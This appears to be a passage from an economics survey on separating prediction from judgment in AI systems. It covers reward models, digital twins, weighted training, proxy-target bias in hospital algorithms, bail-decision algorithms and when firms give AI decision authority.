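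*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in an office. In its running example, a customer-support worker replaces an AI system's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company's system logs both replies. A quality team reviews the correction and approves it as a model answer, which the assistant can retrieve when a similar customer writes in. The two replies also form a preference pair, a record that one answer was better than the other. Engineers can use many such pairs to train an adapter, a small add-on to the model's learned parameters, and build it into the next version of the assistant, so that the worker's decision about one customer affects how the company treats others.

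A correction becomes harder to undo the further it moves along this path. If the company decides that the exception was too generous, it can delete the model answer. It can also delete an adapter, but this removes everything other workers taught it as well. Ekelhart and colleagues add that methods for making a language model forget particular training data can damage its other abilities, and that it is hard to verify whether they worked. In the many-state model, a firm could move a state out of k as easily as into it, but with learned judgment, moving it out may require retraining.

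Ekelhart and colleagues take their main evidence from a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The workers' company introduced an AI assistant that had learned from the conversations of its most successful workers. Productivity then rose by 15 per cent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. Practices that good workers had never written down therefore reached their colleagues through the assistant. But the study doesn't separate judgment, such as knowing when a refund is worth its cost, from the rest of what good workers know. Some of that is what economists call prediction, such as recognising which fault a customer is describing.

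Recorded interventions are also a biased sample of human judgment. When people see a good prediction first, they mostly record vetoes, so the machine gets few examples of people spotting hidden opportunities. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a firm might sometimes withhold the prediction to observe that kind of judgment, accepting worse decisions today in exchange for training data. The machine also learns when people intervene, whether or not they are right to. Agrawal and colleagues note that their model assumes accurate judgment, while psychologists have documented many biases. If a loan officer blocks loans out of prejudice, there are no repayment records for those loans that could correct her or the machine.

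### Learning what people want

A machine that has learned to copy decisions has no basis for choosing when the options change. One remedy is to infer the payoffs behind the decisions, so that the machine can apply them to new options. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a payoff function under which the observed actions would have been the best ones.

Suppose a bank employee approves payments with a 4 per cent probability of fraud and refuses those at 6 per cent, so her cut-off lies somewhere in between. If a missed fraud costs 100, the formula g / (g + c) implies that she treats a wrongful refusal as costing between 4.2 and 6.4. The bank can infer this range from her decisions without asking her, and can use it if the cost of fraud changes later.

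The inference works only if it accounts for what the employee believed when she chose, because a choice shows only the combined effect of prediction and judgment, even though the two are separate in the decision problem. Suppose another employee values a wrongful refusal at 20 but distrusts the fraud detector and thinks the true risk is double the score. She wants to refuse payments when the risk is above 16.7 per cent, so she refuses those scored above 8.3 per cent. If the machine were built to treat the score as her belief, it would estimate that she values a wrongful refusal at about 9, because it would attribute the effect of her pessimistic forecast to less concern for customers.

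Developers of language models more often ask people to compare answers. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If raters prefer granting the hardship exception in 73 of 100 comparisons, the exception gets a score about 1 higher than the refusal. The reward model would give the same scores whether every rater leaned towards the exception or 73 raters always favoured it and 27 never did. In the second case, the raters disagree about what the company owes its customers, and the score doesn't show this. A developer also makes choices about values when it decides which raters to hire and what to ask them to reward.

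A firm can also skip the training and ask a language model to act as a judge, scoring or ranking other work against a stated criterion. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, considers what would happen if such evaluation became very cheap. The article is conceptual and has no data of its own. Hill wrote it in response to Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, but does not treat the vendor's figures on speed and cost as evidence. In one of the two independent measurements he cites, Kohli (2026) asked nine leading language models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, their nine verdicts contained about as much information as two independent votes. A firm that took agreement among nine machine judges as strong confirmation would be badly overconfident.

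The other measurement is closer to a value judgment. Addis and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's repeated ratings of people's creative work with ratings by human experts. ChatGPT was about as consistent as the experts, but its scores differed systematically from theirs in level and spread. Consistent ratings are enough to rank entries in a competition, but a decision with an absolute standard, such as whether any entry deserves funding, also requires first calibrating ChatGPT's scale against the experts'.

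### How closely models reproduce a person's values

To stand in for a particular decision-maker, a model has to capture how she differs from other people. Researchers test this with digital twins, which are language models that receive information about one real person and answer questions as that person would. In early results, twins built from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people reached 85 per cent relative accuracy on a standard American social survey. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by how well people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. On a dataset of 2,058 Americans, twins had an absolute accuracy of 0.72 and a relative accuracy of 0.88.

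*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the most demanding test so far, reported much less favourable results. The researchers invited people from that dataset back for 19 new preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and interest in applying for a job. Many of the materials were new, so their results could not have been in the models' training data. Each twin's prompt contained its person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers used two measures to compare the twins with simpler substitutes. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Correlation shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

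| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement over random answers. Adding demographic facts helped a little, and the difference in accuracy between using those facts and using the full set of answers was not statistically significant. The full set did improve the correlation, but at 0.197 the twins accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The earlier figure of 0.88 does not contradict this, because the study that produced it did not compare the twins with a model given only demographics.

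*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from personality questionnaires. Many of the models it covers gave answers close to what people in general would say, which keeps the average error low but doesn't capture how a particular person would answer. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

These experiments used survey answers from members of the public and models that received their information in a prompt, so they do not show what a newer model could do after training on ten years of one credit committee's decisions. They do suggest that typical judgments are the easiest to encode. A language model can already estimate fairly well what people typically value, and it would probably give a sensible first estimate of how annoyed a customer will be when a shop declines her card. It is much worse at estimating how one person, or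 one bank, differs from the norm. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer is about as close to the true average as the average of ten real people would be. That might be accurate enough for a firm setting a single policy for all its customers, but hardly for one that wants to replace a specific expert.

### Rare cases, private data and unwilling teachers

In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues named three obstacles to machines learning judgment: rare events, privacy, and workers who have reason to sabotage their own replacement.

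A firm can learn little about rare events from its own records. If a hidden cost turns up in one loan out of 5,000 and a bank makes 10,000 loans a year, the bank gets about two examples a year. Language models have loosened this constraint because they can apply general knowledge to a case the firm has never seen. The model that knew nothing about the respondents still scored well above chance on new studies. But it supplied the typical answer, and an unusual case needs judgment mainly when the typical answer is wrong. The loan officer has also seen only those few examples, so her advantage has to come from reasoning by analogy, which the working paper lists among the marks of judgment but does not model.

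Protecting clients' privacy depends partly on separating a worker's judgment from the details of the case. Ekelhart and colleagues observe that logs of a worker's interactions with an assistant mix her judgment with clients' names and circumstances. Removing those details can make the judgment impossible to learn from, since the hardship exception made sense only because of that customer's situation, but keeping enough of them to explain it can compromise the customer's privacy. Rules and templates are easier to clean, but they contain only the judgment that someone has already put into words.

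*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether professionals are willing to pass on their expertise. Sixty-one full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management completed simulated tasks from their own line of work. In one task, an employee complained in confidence about a manager and the participant had to decide what to do. A language model then turned each participant's output, written reasoning and conversations into a reusable guide, which the participant could correct. Finally, the researchers asked whether the organisation could store the material for reuse. They had randomly assigned participants to be told that the users would be either other professionals or AI systems.

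Fewer participants agreed when the users were AI systems. In that case, participants expected to lose more influence and control over their expertise, and they mentioned being replaced in their written answers. Those who did agree shared conversations least often, partly because these contained sensitive information, so privacy and unwillingness overlap as obstacles. The sample was small, and nobody's job depended on the answer. The experiment also did not test sabotage, which is harder to observe than refusal.

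Workers outside an experiment may have less choice. Ekelhart and colleagues argue that where work runs through an AI assistant, withholding expertise can mean giving up the tools of the job. They mention a programme at Meta that records employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, go further, arguing that experts will rationally turn their own tacit knowledge into training data, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". This is compatible with the expectation of sabotage, because the incentive to refuse depends on how many others have the same knowledge. An expert who refuses protects little if her colleagues' records are enough to train the machine, so each may contribute even though they would all have been better off refusing together. Resistance should therefore be strongest where only a few people have the necessary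 knowledge.

### Predicting a value and deciding one

Even if these obstacles disappeared and a machine could predict perfectly what any person would value, it would still matter whether the decision called for reporting someone's values or making a choice about them.

The university has to decide whether it exists mainly to produce research or to educate its region. A machine given the minutes of every trustees' meeting might predict how the trustees would vote. Their vote would show whether the prediction was right, but the vote itself can't be wrong in that sense, because the trustees are settling the question, and they may settle it differently after hearing a new argument. If the university cancelled the meeting and acted on the prediction, it would be relying on a good guess about a decision that no one had made. By contrast, the number of customers who leave the bank after a wrongful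 refusal is a matter of fact, so the bank should use the best predictor to estimate it.

Hill similarly distinguishes evaluation, which measures something against a criterion, from authorisation, in which someone with the right to decide judges that the grounds are good enough to commit the organisation. A machine may evaluate very well without gaining the right to authorise. People can also authorise in advance by approving a policy that a machine then applies, so the person with the right to decide need not be present in each case.

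The line between prediction and judgment has practical consequences in employment. Ekelhart and colleagues ask whether a company may keep consulting a recognisable simulation of an employee who has left. With an accurate simulation, the company can get her opinion on cases that arise after she leaves. But she can no longer change her mind, object to how the company uses the answer or take responsibility for it. These problems remain however accurate the simulation is, so testing its accuracy can't settle whether the company should rely on it.

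### Whether judgment is becoming abundant

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, disagrees with Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, arguing that judgment is no longer the scarce input. He writes that a language model produces "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost when it ranks job applications or drafts a peer review. In his account, the scarce things become proof that someone has checked the output, knowledge of where it came from, the authority to make it binding, and a community's willingness to accept decisions it has delegated to machines.

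Lovén's essay is an opinion piece, and part of the disagreement is about words. He counts a list of possible diagnoses as judgment, but the economists would call it prediction. Ranking job applications is a better example for him, because the ranking depends on how much the employer values experience relative to promise. His qualifier "competent-looking" also concedes that the judgment may only appear competent. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) says more bluntly that what has become easy to produce is "not judgment but its counterfeit", since the output arrives without any verification.

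In the many-state model, suppose a machine imitates human judgment instantly but picks the wrong action in a share q of cases. A mistake loses 4 where the risky action would have paid 14, and 10 where it would have paid 0. The average loss per mistake is 7, so the machine's decisions are worth 12 − 7q. A person who judges every case without error gets 10.8 because of delay. The firm might also have her check only the cases in which the machine proposes the risky action, at the same speed as she judges cases from scratch.

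| Machine's error rate, q | Machine decides alone | Person checks proposed risks | Person judges every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.65 | 11.21 | 10.80 |
| 10% | 11.30 | 11.12 | 10.80 |
| 20% | 10.60 | 10.94 | 10.80 |
| 30% | 9.90 | 10.76 | 10.80 |

An imperfect imitation of human judgment can still displace people. With these payoffs, the firm does best to leave the machine alone when it errs in fewer than about 13 per cent of cases, and to have people judge every case only when the error rate is above about 28 per cent. But the firm has to know the error rate to choose, and it can learn the rate only by having someone competent judge a sample of cases properly. If it has the wrong figure, relying on the machine's judgment can leave it worse off than always taking the safe action, which has a payoff of 10.

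The case that human judgment will stay scarce is strongest for checking machines' work. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, so machines will increasingly do work that nobody can afford to check. They say AI succeeded early in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly argues that cheap output is of limited use to firms buying AI services when confirming its quality takes professional expertise. The paper adds that this obstacle should shrink if verification is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it. The obvious investment is in using other AI models as checkers, but Kohli's nine judges show that this is weak because models that share blind spots will approve each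 other's mistakes.

The law creates some of the scarcity of human judgment. Lovén points out that a licensed physician must still sign a prescription even when a model has done much of the reasoning behind it. The price of the service then reflects the number of licence holders, while the cost of producing its content falls sharply. The physician is paid for bearing responsibility, and her income depends on legislators keeping the requirement. West and Cosimano (2026), whose theory Hill summarises, similarly define the judgment that stays scarce as accountable action under uncertainty that no one can remove. Hill thinks both sides can be right because they describe different activities, whose costs need not fall together.

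Hill hypothesises that cheaper machine evaluation might increase the work left for people, much as William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal could raise the total amount burned. Suppose a bank's staff review 1,000 of its 10,000 daily transactions. If a machine can evaluate all 10,000 and refers 5 per cent to staff, they have 500 to review. If it refers 15 per cent, they have 1,500. Whether their work grows or shrinks depends on how quickly the bank encodes their answers to the referred cases, which is again the race between m and k.

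Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate the routine work through which junior staff learn, so fewer people will later be able to verify what the machines do. In the model, λ̂ would fall just as the remaining cases became harder. Firms would then find encoding increasingly attractive compared with human judgment, even if the machines had not improved, and would have fewer people who could tell how often the encoded judgments were wrong.

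## Value choices already contained in a prediction

Firms encode judgment on purpose, but value choices also enter systems that their makers describe as pure predictors. Developers decide which outcome a model predicts, how heavily training penalises each kind of error, and whether users see a probability or a yes/no answer. Each can favour some payoffs over others before the person meant to supply the judgment sees the prediction.

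### When the two can be separated

In the founding chapter's decision problem, prediction and judgment can be fully separated. A decision-maker who has a calibrated probability for every state that matters can calculate the expected payoff of each action under any payoff function. A bank can therefore later change how it values its customers without retraining its fraud detector.

Calibration alone doesn't make a prediction useful. If 2 per cent of payments are fraudulent, a machine that gives every payment a 2 per cent probability of fraud is calibrated, but the bank can't use it to choose which payments to refuse. A bank that loses 100 from a missed fraud and 5 from a wrongful refusal would approve everything and lose 2 per payment on average. Another calibrated machine might give nine tenths of the payments a probability of zero and the rest 20 per cent. The average probability is still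 2 per cent, but the bank can now refuse the risky tenth, which reduces its average loss to 0.4 per payment.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses the general form of this result to examine when the framework's central separation holds. The expected payoff of any single action is a straight line in the probability. A decision-maker picks whichever line is highest, so the value of the decision curves upwards. Spreading calibrated probabilities further around the same average therefore can never make her worse off, whatever her payoffs are.

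The harder requirement is that the machine cover every state that matters, because which states matter depends on the payoffs. The imagined radiology machine reports whether a liver mass is benign, malignant or not real. That may be enough for a patient of 50. For a patient of 90, the decision to operate depends on whether a malignant mass would grow fast enough to harm her in the years she has left, but the machine does not distinguish fast growth from slow. No cut-off on the 33.3 per cent figure can recover that difference. Separating prediction from judgment therefore works for payoff functions that vary only with the states the machine reports, and somebody chose those states with certain decisions in mind.

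### Flags and the argument from inductive risk

Many systems report a flag instead of a probability. A bank's cut-off depends on the costs of its two possible errors, so a flag raised at 50 per cent suits only a bank for which wrongly refusing a payment costs as much as missing a fraud. Suppose that, of 1,000 payments, a model would give 900 a 1 per cent probability of fraud, 80 a 10 per cent probability and 20 an 80 per cent probability, and that a missed fraud costs 100. The system would flag only the last 20. If the probabilities are accurate, the group of 80 would contain about 8 frauds, costing 800 in total if missed, but the bank could not distinguish that group from the 900 lower-risk payments.

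| Loss from refusing an honest customer | Total expected loss with a flag at 50% | Total expected loss with the bank's own cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,720 | 1,280 |
| 20 | 1,780 | 1,780 |

The flag does not harm the second bank, because none of these payments scored between its cut-off and 50 per cent. The first bank loses 440, and it cannot recover that loss by thinking more carefully about its customers. Of the 980 payments without a flag, 17 are fraudulent on average, or 1.7 per cent. That is below the bank's cut-off of 4.8 per cent, so it approves them all, including the 80 it would have refused if it had seen their scores.

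Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Flagging a payment as fraudulent is accepting a hypothesis in Rudner's sense, so a fraud detection system's threshold reflects somebody's view of how bad it is to flag a legitimate payment compared with missing a fraudulent one.

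Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the values to whoever has to act. Jeffrey noted that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and that a mistake may matter far more in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. His proposal is essentially the economists' separation of prediction from judgment, and it is a good answer to the problem of flags.

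Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a probability means accepting another hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. One way to avoid this is to report the uncertainty about the probability too. Gregor Betz defended a version of this in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. For an unfamiliar kind of payment, a fraud detector might then report a risk between 2 and 8 per cent. This range shows uncertainty that a single figure would hide, but it includes the first bank's cut-off, so the bank needs a further rule for acting when it doesn't know the probability. The economists' decision problem has no such rule, since it assumes a single probability distribution over states.

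Hedging the final report also does little about choices that people make while producing the data. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses a study of the chemical dioxin in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a rate. Machine learning depends on labels of this kind. If the radiologists who label training images call doubtful masses malignant because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, the model's probabilities will reflect their caution and still appear perfectly calibrated when tested against those labels. Leaving the values to the user would require keeping the radiologists' doubts in the training data, which developers could do, for example, by recording each radiologist's opinion separately.

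### Error costs in training

Developers also put values into a model openly, by making some errors count for more than others during training. Suppose they weight each fraudulent payment by w₁ and each honest one by w₀. Under the usual training loss, the best score for a payment whose true probability of fraud is q is then

w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

With weights of 20 and 1, a payment with a 10 per cent chance of fraud gets a score of 69 per cent. This suits the bank whose errors cost 100 and 5, because the score passes 50 per cent exactly where the probability of fraud passes the bank's cut-off. But a bank whose errors cost 100 and 20 would refuse every payment with more than about a 1 per cent chance of fraud if it treated the score as a probability.

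Anyone who knows the weights can reverse the formula and recover q, so distorted scores are a fairly minor problem. Gans is more concerned that weights change what a model learns. Data and computing capacity are limited, and developers add penalties that discourage extreme scores. The model therefore learns to distinguish between cases only if doing so reduces the loss enough.

A hospital example with invented numbers shows how weighting a model's training to reflect the hospital's preferences can lead to worse decisions. Suppose 30 per cent of patients have a disease, and the hospital assigns a loss of 6 to leaving a sick patient untreated and 4 to treating a healthy one. It should then treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 40 per cent. A model trained without weights divides the patients into two equal groups, with probabilities of 10 and 50 per cent. The hospital treats the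 second group, and its expected loss is 1.3 per patient. Suppose a model trained with weights separates sick from healthy patients less well, so that the two groups' probabilities are 25 and 35 per cent even after its scores are corrected. Neither group reaches the cut-off, so the hospital treats nobody and its expected loss rises to 1.8 per patient.

Gans proves that this pattern holds generally under certain conditions. If putting preferences into training lowers the reward for informative distinctions, the resulting probabilities are less spread out, and training without preferences is at least as good for every payoff function, including the one from which the developers took the weights. Gans presents this result as support for work by David Autor, Andrew Caplin and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained without weights and adjusted afterwards could do better even when judged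 by the weighted measure.

The theorem's conditions are fairly demanding. The main proof covers outcomes with two values, and it assumes that one of the two trained models is more informative than the other overall, which excludes cases where each is better at different distinctions. The condition on rewards also depends on the scale of the weights, as Gans acknowledges. Weights of 1 and 0.05 lower the reward for information, so the theorem applies. Weights of 20 and 1 have the same ratio but raise the reward at almost every probability, so weighted training could produce the more informative model. The theorem is a reason to try unweighted training first, but it does not prove that unweighted training is always better.

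Removing the weights doesn't make training entirely neutral. Two common training losses, the log loss and the Brier score, reward a model for reporting its true probability. The Brier score is the squared error, while the log loss depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Gans shows that, at a fixed scale, the log loss gives more reward for telling cases apart. From his formulas, its reward is twice the Brier score's for cases near 50 per cent, but about 50 times as large for cases near 1 per cent. A developer who chooses the Brier score therefore gives up relatively more accuracy about rare events, which matters when screening for a rare cancer but hardly at all when the cut-off is 50 per cent.

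The case for putting payoffs into training is strongest when people find probabilities hard to use. Gans assumes that predictions with more information take more attention to use. Suppose a tool that gives full probabilities would improve a nurse's decisions by 10 but take attention worth 6, while a cruder tool with the hospital's preferences built in would improve them by 7 and take attention worth 2. The cruder tool is better, with a net gain of 5 rather than 4. If the attention were worth half as much, the full tool would be better, with a net gain of 7 rather than 6. If it were worth twice as much, the nurse would ignore the full tool but still gain 3 from the cruder one.

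This reversal depends on users having to use the tool as it is. Gans points out that a designer can often train the model without preferences and then simplify what people see, for instance by sorting patients into risk groups or displaying a recommendation. The nurse again gets a flag with a cut-off that somebody else set, but the hospital can inspect that cut-off and change it without retraining the model. It couldn't do this if the preferences had shaped what the model learned.

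Gans applies the same reasoning to language models that developers have tuned on people's comparisons of answers. In the standard version, tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/t), where r is the answer's reward and a smaller t means stronger tuning, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose an untuned model gives a brief answer and a thorough answer equally often, and the brief one has a reward of 0.8 and the thorough one 0.6. The tuned model gives the brief answer 88 per cent of the time when t is 0.1 and 98 per cent of the time when t is 0.05.

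If everyone wants brief answers, tuning is a clear improvement. But a user who needs thorough answers could ask for five drafts and keep the best, and at least one would be thorough 97 per cent of the time with the untuned model, 47 per cent with the mildly tuned one and 9 per cent with the aggressively tuned one. Gans's formal comparison favours the untuned model because it assumes that the system can find the best of all possible answers once it knows what the user wants. If there is time for only one draft, tuning may be the better choice even for a company whose users differ.

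Language-model products also contain scoring models that estimate whether an answer is acceptable. Gans recommends training these with an unweighted loss and setting the threshold later. That works if a company only wants to be more certain that answers comply with its policy. If it changes the policy itself, such as whether medical advice is acceptable, moving the threshold won't help, because the model still estimates whether answers comply with the old policy.

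### Choosing what to predict

Developers often can't observe the outcome that matters, so they train the model on a measurable substitute, called a proxy target. Agrawal and colleagues left the choice of measures out of their economic model, but in their conclusion they list it first among the subjects for further research. They note that computer scientists call it "the choice of surrogates" and that it affects both predictions and decisions.

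The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th.

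The algorithm didn't use race, and it accurately predicted medical spending in the following year. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to poorer access to care and to how the health system treats them. The scores therefore understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients, even though they predicted spending accurately.

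To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new algorithms in the same way on different targets. In the top 3 per cent by predicted cost, 14.1 per cent of patients were Black, compared with 26.7 per cent by predicted chronic conditions. (The simulation gives a higher figure partly because it used patients' recorded illnesses, while the new algorithms had to predict them.)

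Cost was an understandable target, because the programmes exist partly to save money and a Society of Actuaries evaluation had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead predict health itself, or avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays. A hospital that cares mostly about its budget would choose a different target from one that cares mostly about illness. The resulting scores would rank patients differently, so neither hospital could get its preferred ranking by moving the cut-off on the other's score.

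Doctors had contextual information about their patients and were free to disagree with the score, but their judgment corrected little of the effect of the target. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each level of the score would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each level would have given 26.9 per cent.

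The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later presented AEquity, a method for catching such problems earlier, and tested it on the health-cost data. Using a sample of 1,024 patients, it compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets. It reports that small samples are enough to identify which target is least biased between groups, although people still have to propose the targets to compare.

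*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have passed the algorithm, because cost is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The mistake was treating use as need, and someone had to compare the two to find it.

A proxy target also affects which information a model should use. Developers usually include all the information they have, assuming that useless information does no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this assumption can be wrong. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and for a quarter in another. Two people with four past arrests each have probably committed about eight offences in the first neighbourhood and sixteen in the second. If the neighbourhood has no effect of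 its own on crime, the second person is more likely to offend again. But in the paper's mathematical model, the first person is more likely to be arrested again, so adding the neighbourhood as an input improves predictions of arrest and worsens predictions of crime.

For a simple case, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule is to leave out a piece of information if, given everything else in the model, it is related to the proxy and to the true outcome in opposite directions. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more information is still better. They tested the idea on the synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available variables and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases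 the next year, whatever the size of the programme, and it also selected more Black patients.

Nobody has records of crime equivalent to the hospital's medical records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests but had to simulate actual offending, and whether including the neighbourhood improved predictions depended on their assumptions about offending. A developer in that position has to decide which variables to include based on a theory of how arrests relate to crime, and can't get that theory from the arrest data.

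### Payoffs that the target leaves out

Even when people care about the outcome being predicted, it may be only one of several they care about. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared an algorithm with New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, using data on more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. In their simulations, the algorithm could have reduced pre-trial crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

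Comparing judges with an algorithm on flight risk alone may be unfair to the judges. Suppose a judge has to detain one of two defendants, with flight risks of 32 and 30 per cent, and the riskier one is the only carer of small children. If she detains the other defendant, she has made an error by the algorithm's measure but perhaps a good decision by her own. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. An algorithm can beat people on the outcome it predicts while ignoring other outcomes they were weighing against it, and their good decisions will then look like prediction errors in the data.

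New York state law required judges to consider only the risk of flight when setting bail, which made the state a favourable place to test whether judges were pursuing other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other outcomes the judges might have cared about. The algorithm's choices reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could also reduce racial disparities in jailing. Concern for these outcomes is therefore a much less plausible explanation for the judges' performance. The judges may still have had aims that the records don't contain, such as keeping a parent at home or a worker in a job.

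The researchers also could not know whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court if released. To get around this, they used the fact that some judges are stricter than others but receive similar cases. They had the algorithm choose more defendants to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, then compared the results with those of stricter judges.

Prat's example of university admissions has both problems. A university sees grades only for the applicants it admitted who then enrolled. An algorithm might predict those grades better than the admissions staff, but the staff may have passed over some likely high scorers to protect the university's long-term reputation. Prat suggests using theory-driven studies of the past or qualitative research to find out how grades relate to that goal. Obermeyer's team also had the hospital's diagnoses and laboratory results, so it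 could show that cost was a poor stand-in for illness. A university has no comparable record of how its graduates turned out, and compiling one might take decades.

### When people respond to the predictor

All of these problems could arise even if people don't know that a machine is scoring them. If they do know and can change their behavior, the probabilities themselves may depend on the decision-maker's payoffs.

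Suppose that 10 per cent of large card payments and 2 per cent of small ones are fraudulent. A strict bank with a cut-off of 4.8 per cent refuses the large payments, so fraudsters switch to small ones. The rates become, say, 1 per cent for large and 6 per cent for small, and the bank's rule is now wrong in both cases. If the bank reverses the rule, the fraudsters switch back. A lenient bank with a cut-off of 16.7 per cent approves everything, so fraudsters have no reason to change and the original figures remain correct for that bank. A vendor who sells a detector to both banks can't give them the same calibrated probabilities. The right probabilities depend on the cut-off each bank will choose, so a bank can no longer take the prediction first and apply its judgment afterwards.

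Computer scientists call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of that name by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. They showed that if people's behaviour changes only a little when the model changes, repeated retraining can settle on a model that accurately predicts the behaviour it causes. Even then, another model might have produced better results by causing different behaviour. In the card example, behaviour changes too sharply for retraining to settle on any fixed rule of this kind. The strict bank might do best to refuse some payments of each size at random.

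Past data cannot describe such responses in advance, so Prat sees no solution except to estimate a structural model, which represents what the other people want and predicts how they would react. To predict how applicants would respond to new admissions criteria, a university would first need to estimate their payoffs, that is, how much they value a place and what they would give up to look like better candidates.

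## When a firm lets AI make the decision

In the models so far, a person either makes the decision using a machine's prediction or writes a rule beforehand for the machine to apply. A firm can also give an AI system the right to choose the action. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modeled when a firm should do this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a firm may do better to leave the decision with an employee whose aims differ slightly from its own, because she works harder when the decision is hers to make.

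### How authority affects effort

The model adapts Aghion and Tirole's account of formal and real authority. A principal, here a firm, must pick one of several projects, and nobody knows at first what each is worth. One project is best for the firm and gives it B. Another is the employee's favourite and gives her b. The firm receives only αB from her favourite, and she receives only βb from the firm's, where α and β lie between 0 and 1. (This α is unrelated to payoff judgment in the 2025 model.) Doing nothing yields zero, and choosing blindly is worse.

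An AI finds the firm's best project with probability E. The employee learns which project she prefers with probability e, which is her effort, at a personal cost g(e). The firm first decides who has the final say, and she then chooses how hard to work. If she has the final say, she takes her favourite when she has found it and otherwise follows the AI's recommendation, if there is one. The firm expects

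eαB + (1 − e)EB.

If the AI has the final say, her recommendation matters only when the AI finds nothing, and the firm expects

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The AI in this model learns the payoffs of projects, a task that Gans's papers with Agrawal and Goldfarb had reserved for humans and called judgment. Because the AI can also judge, the firm's reason for keeping a person in charge is now that it wants her to make the effort.

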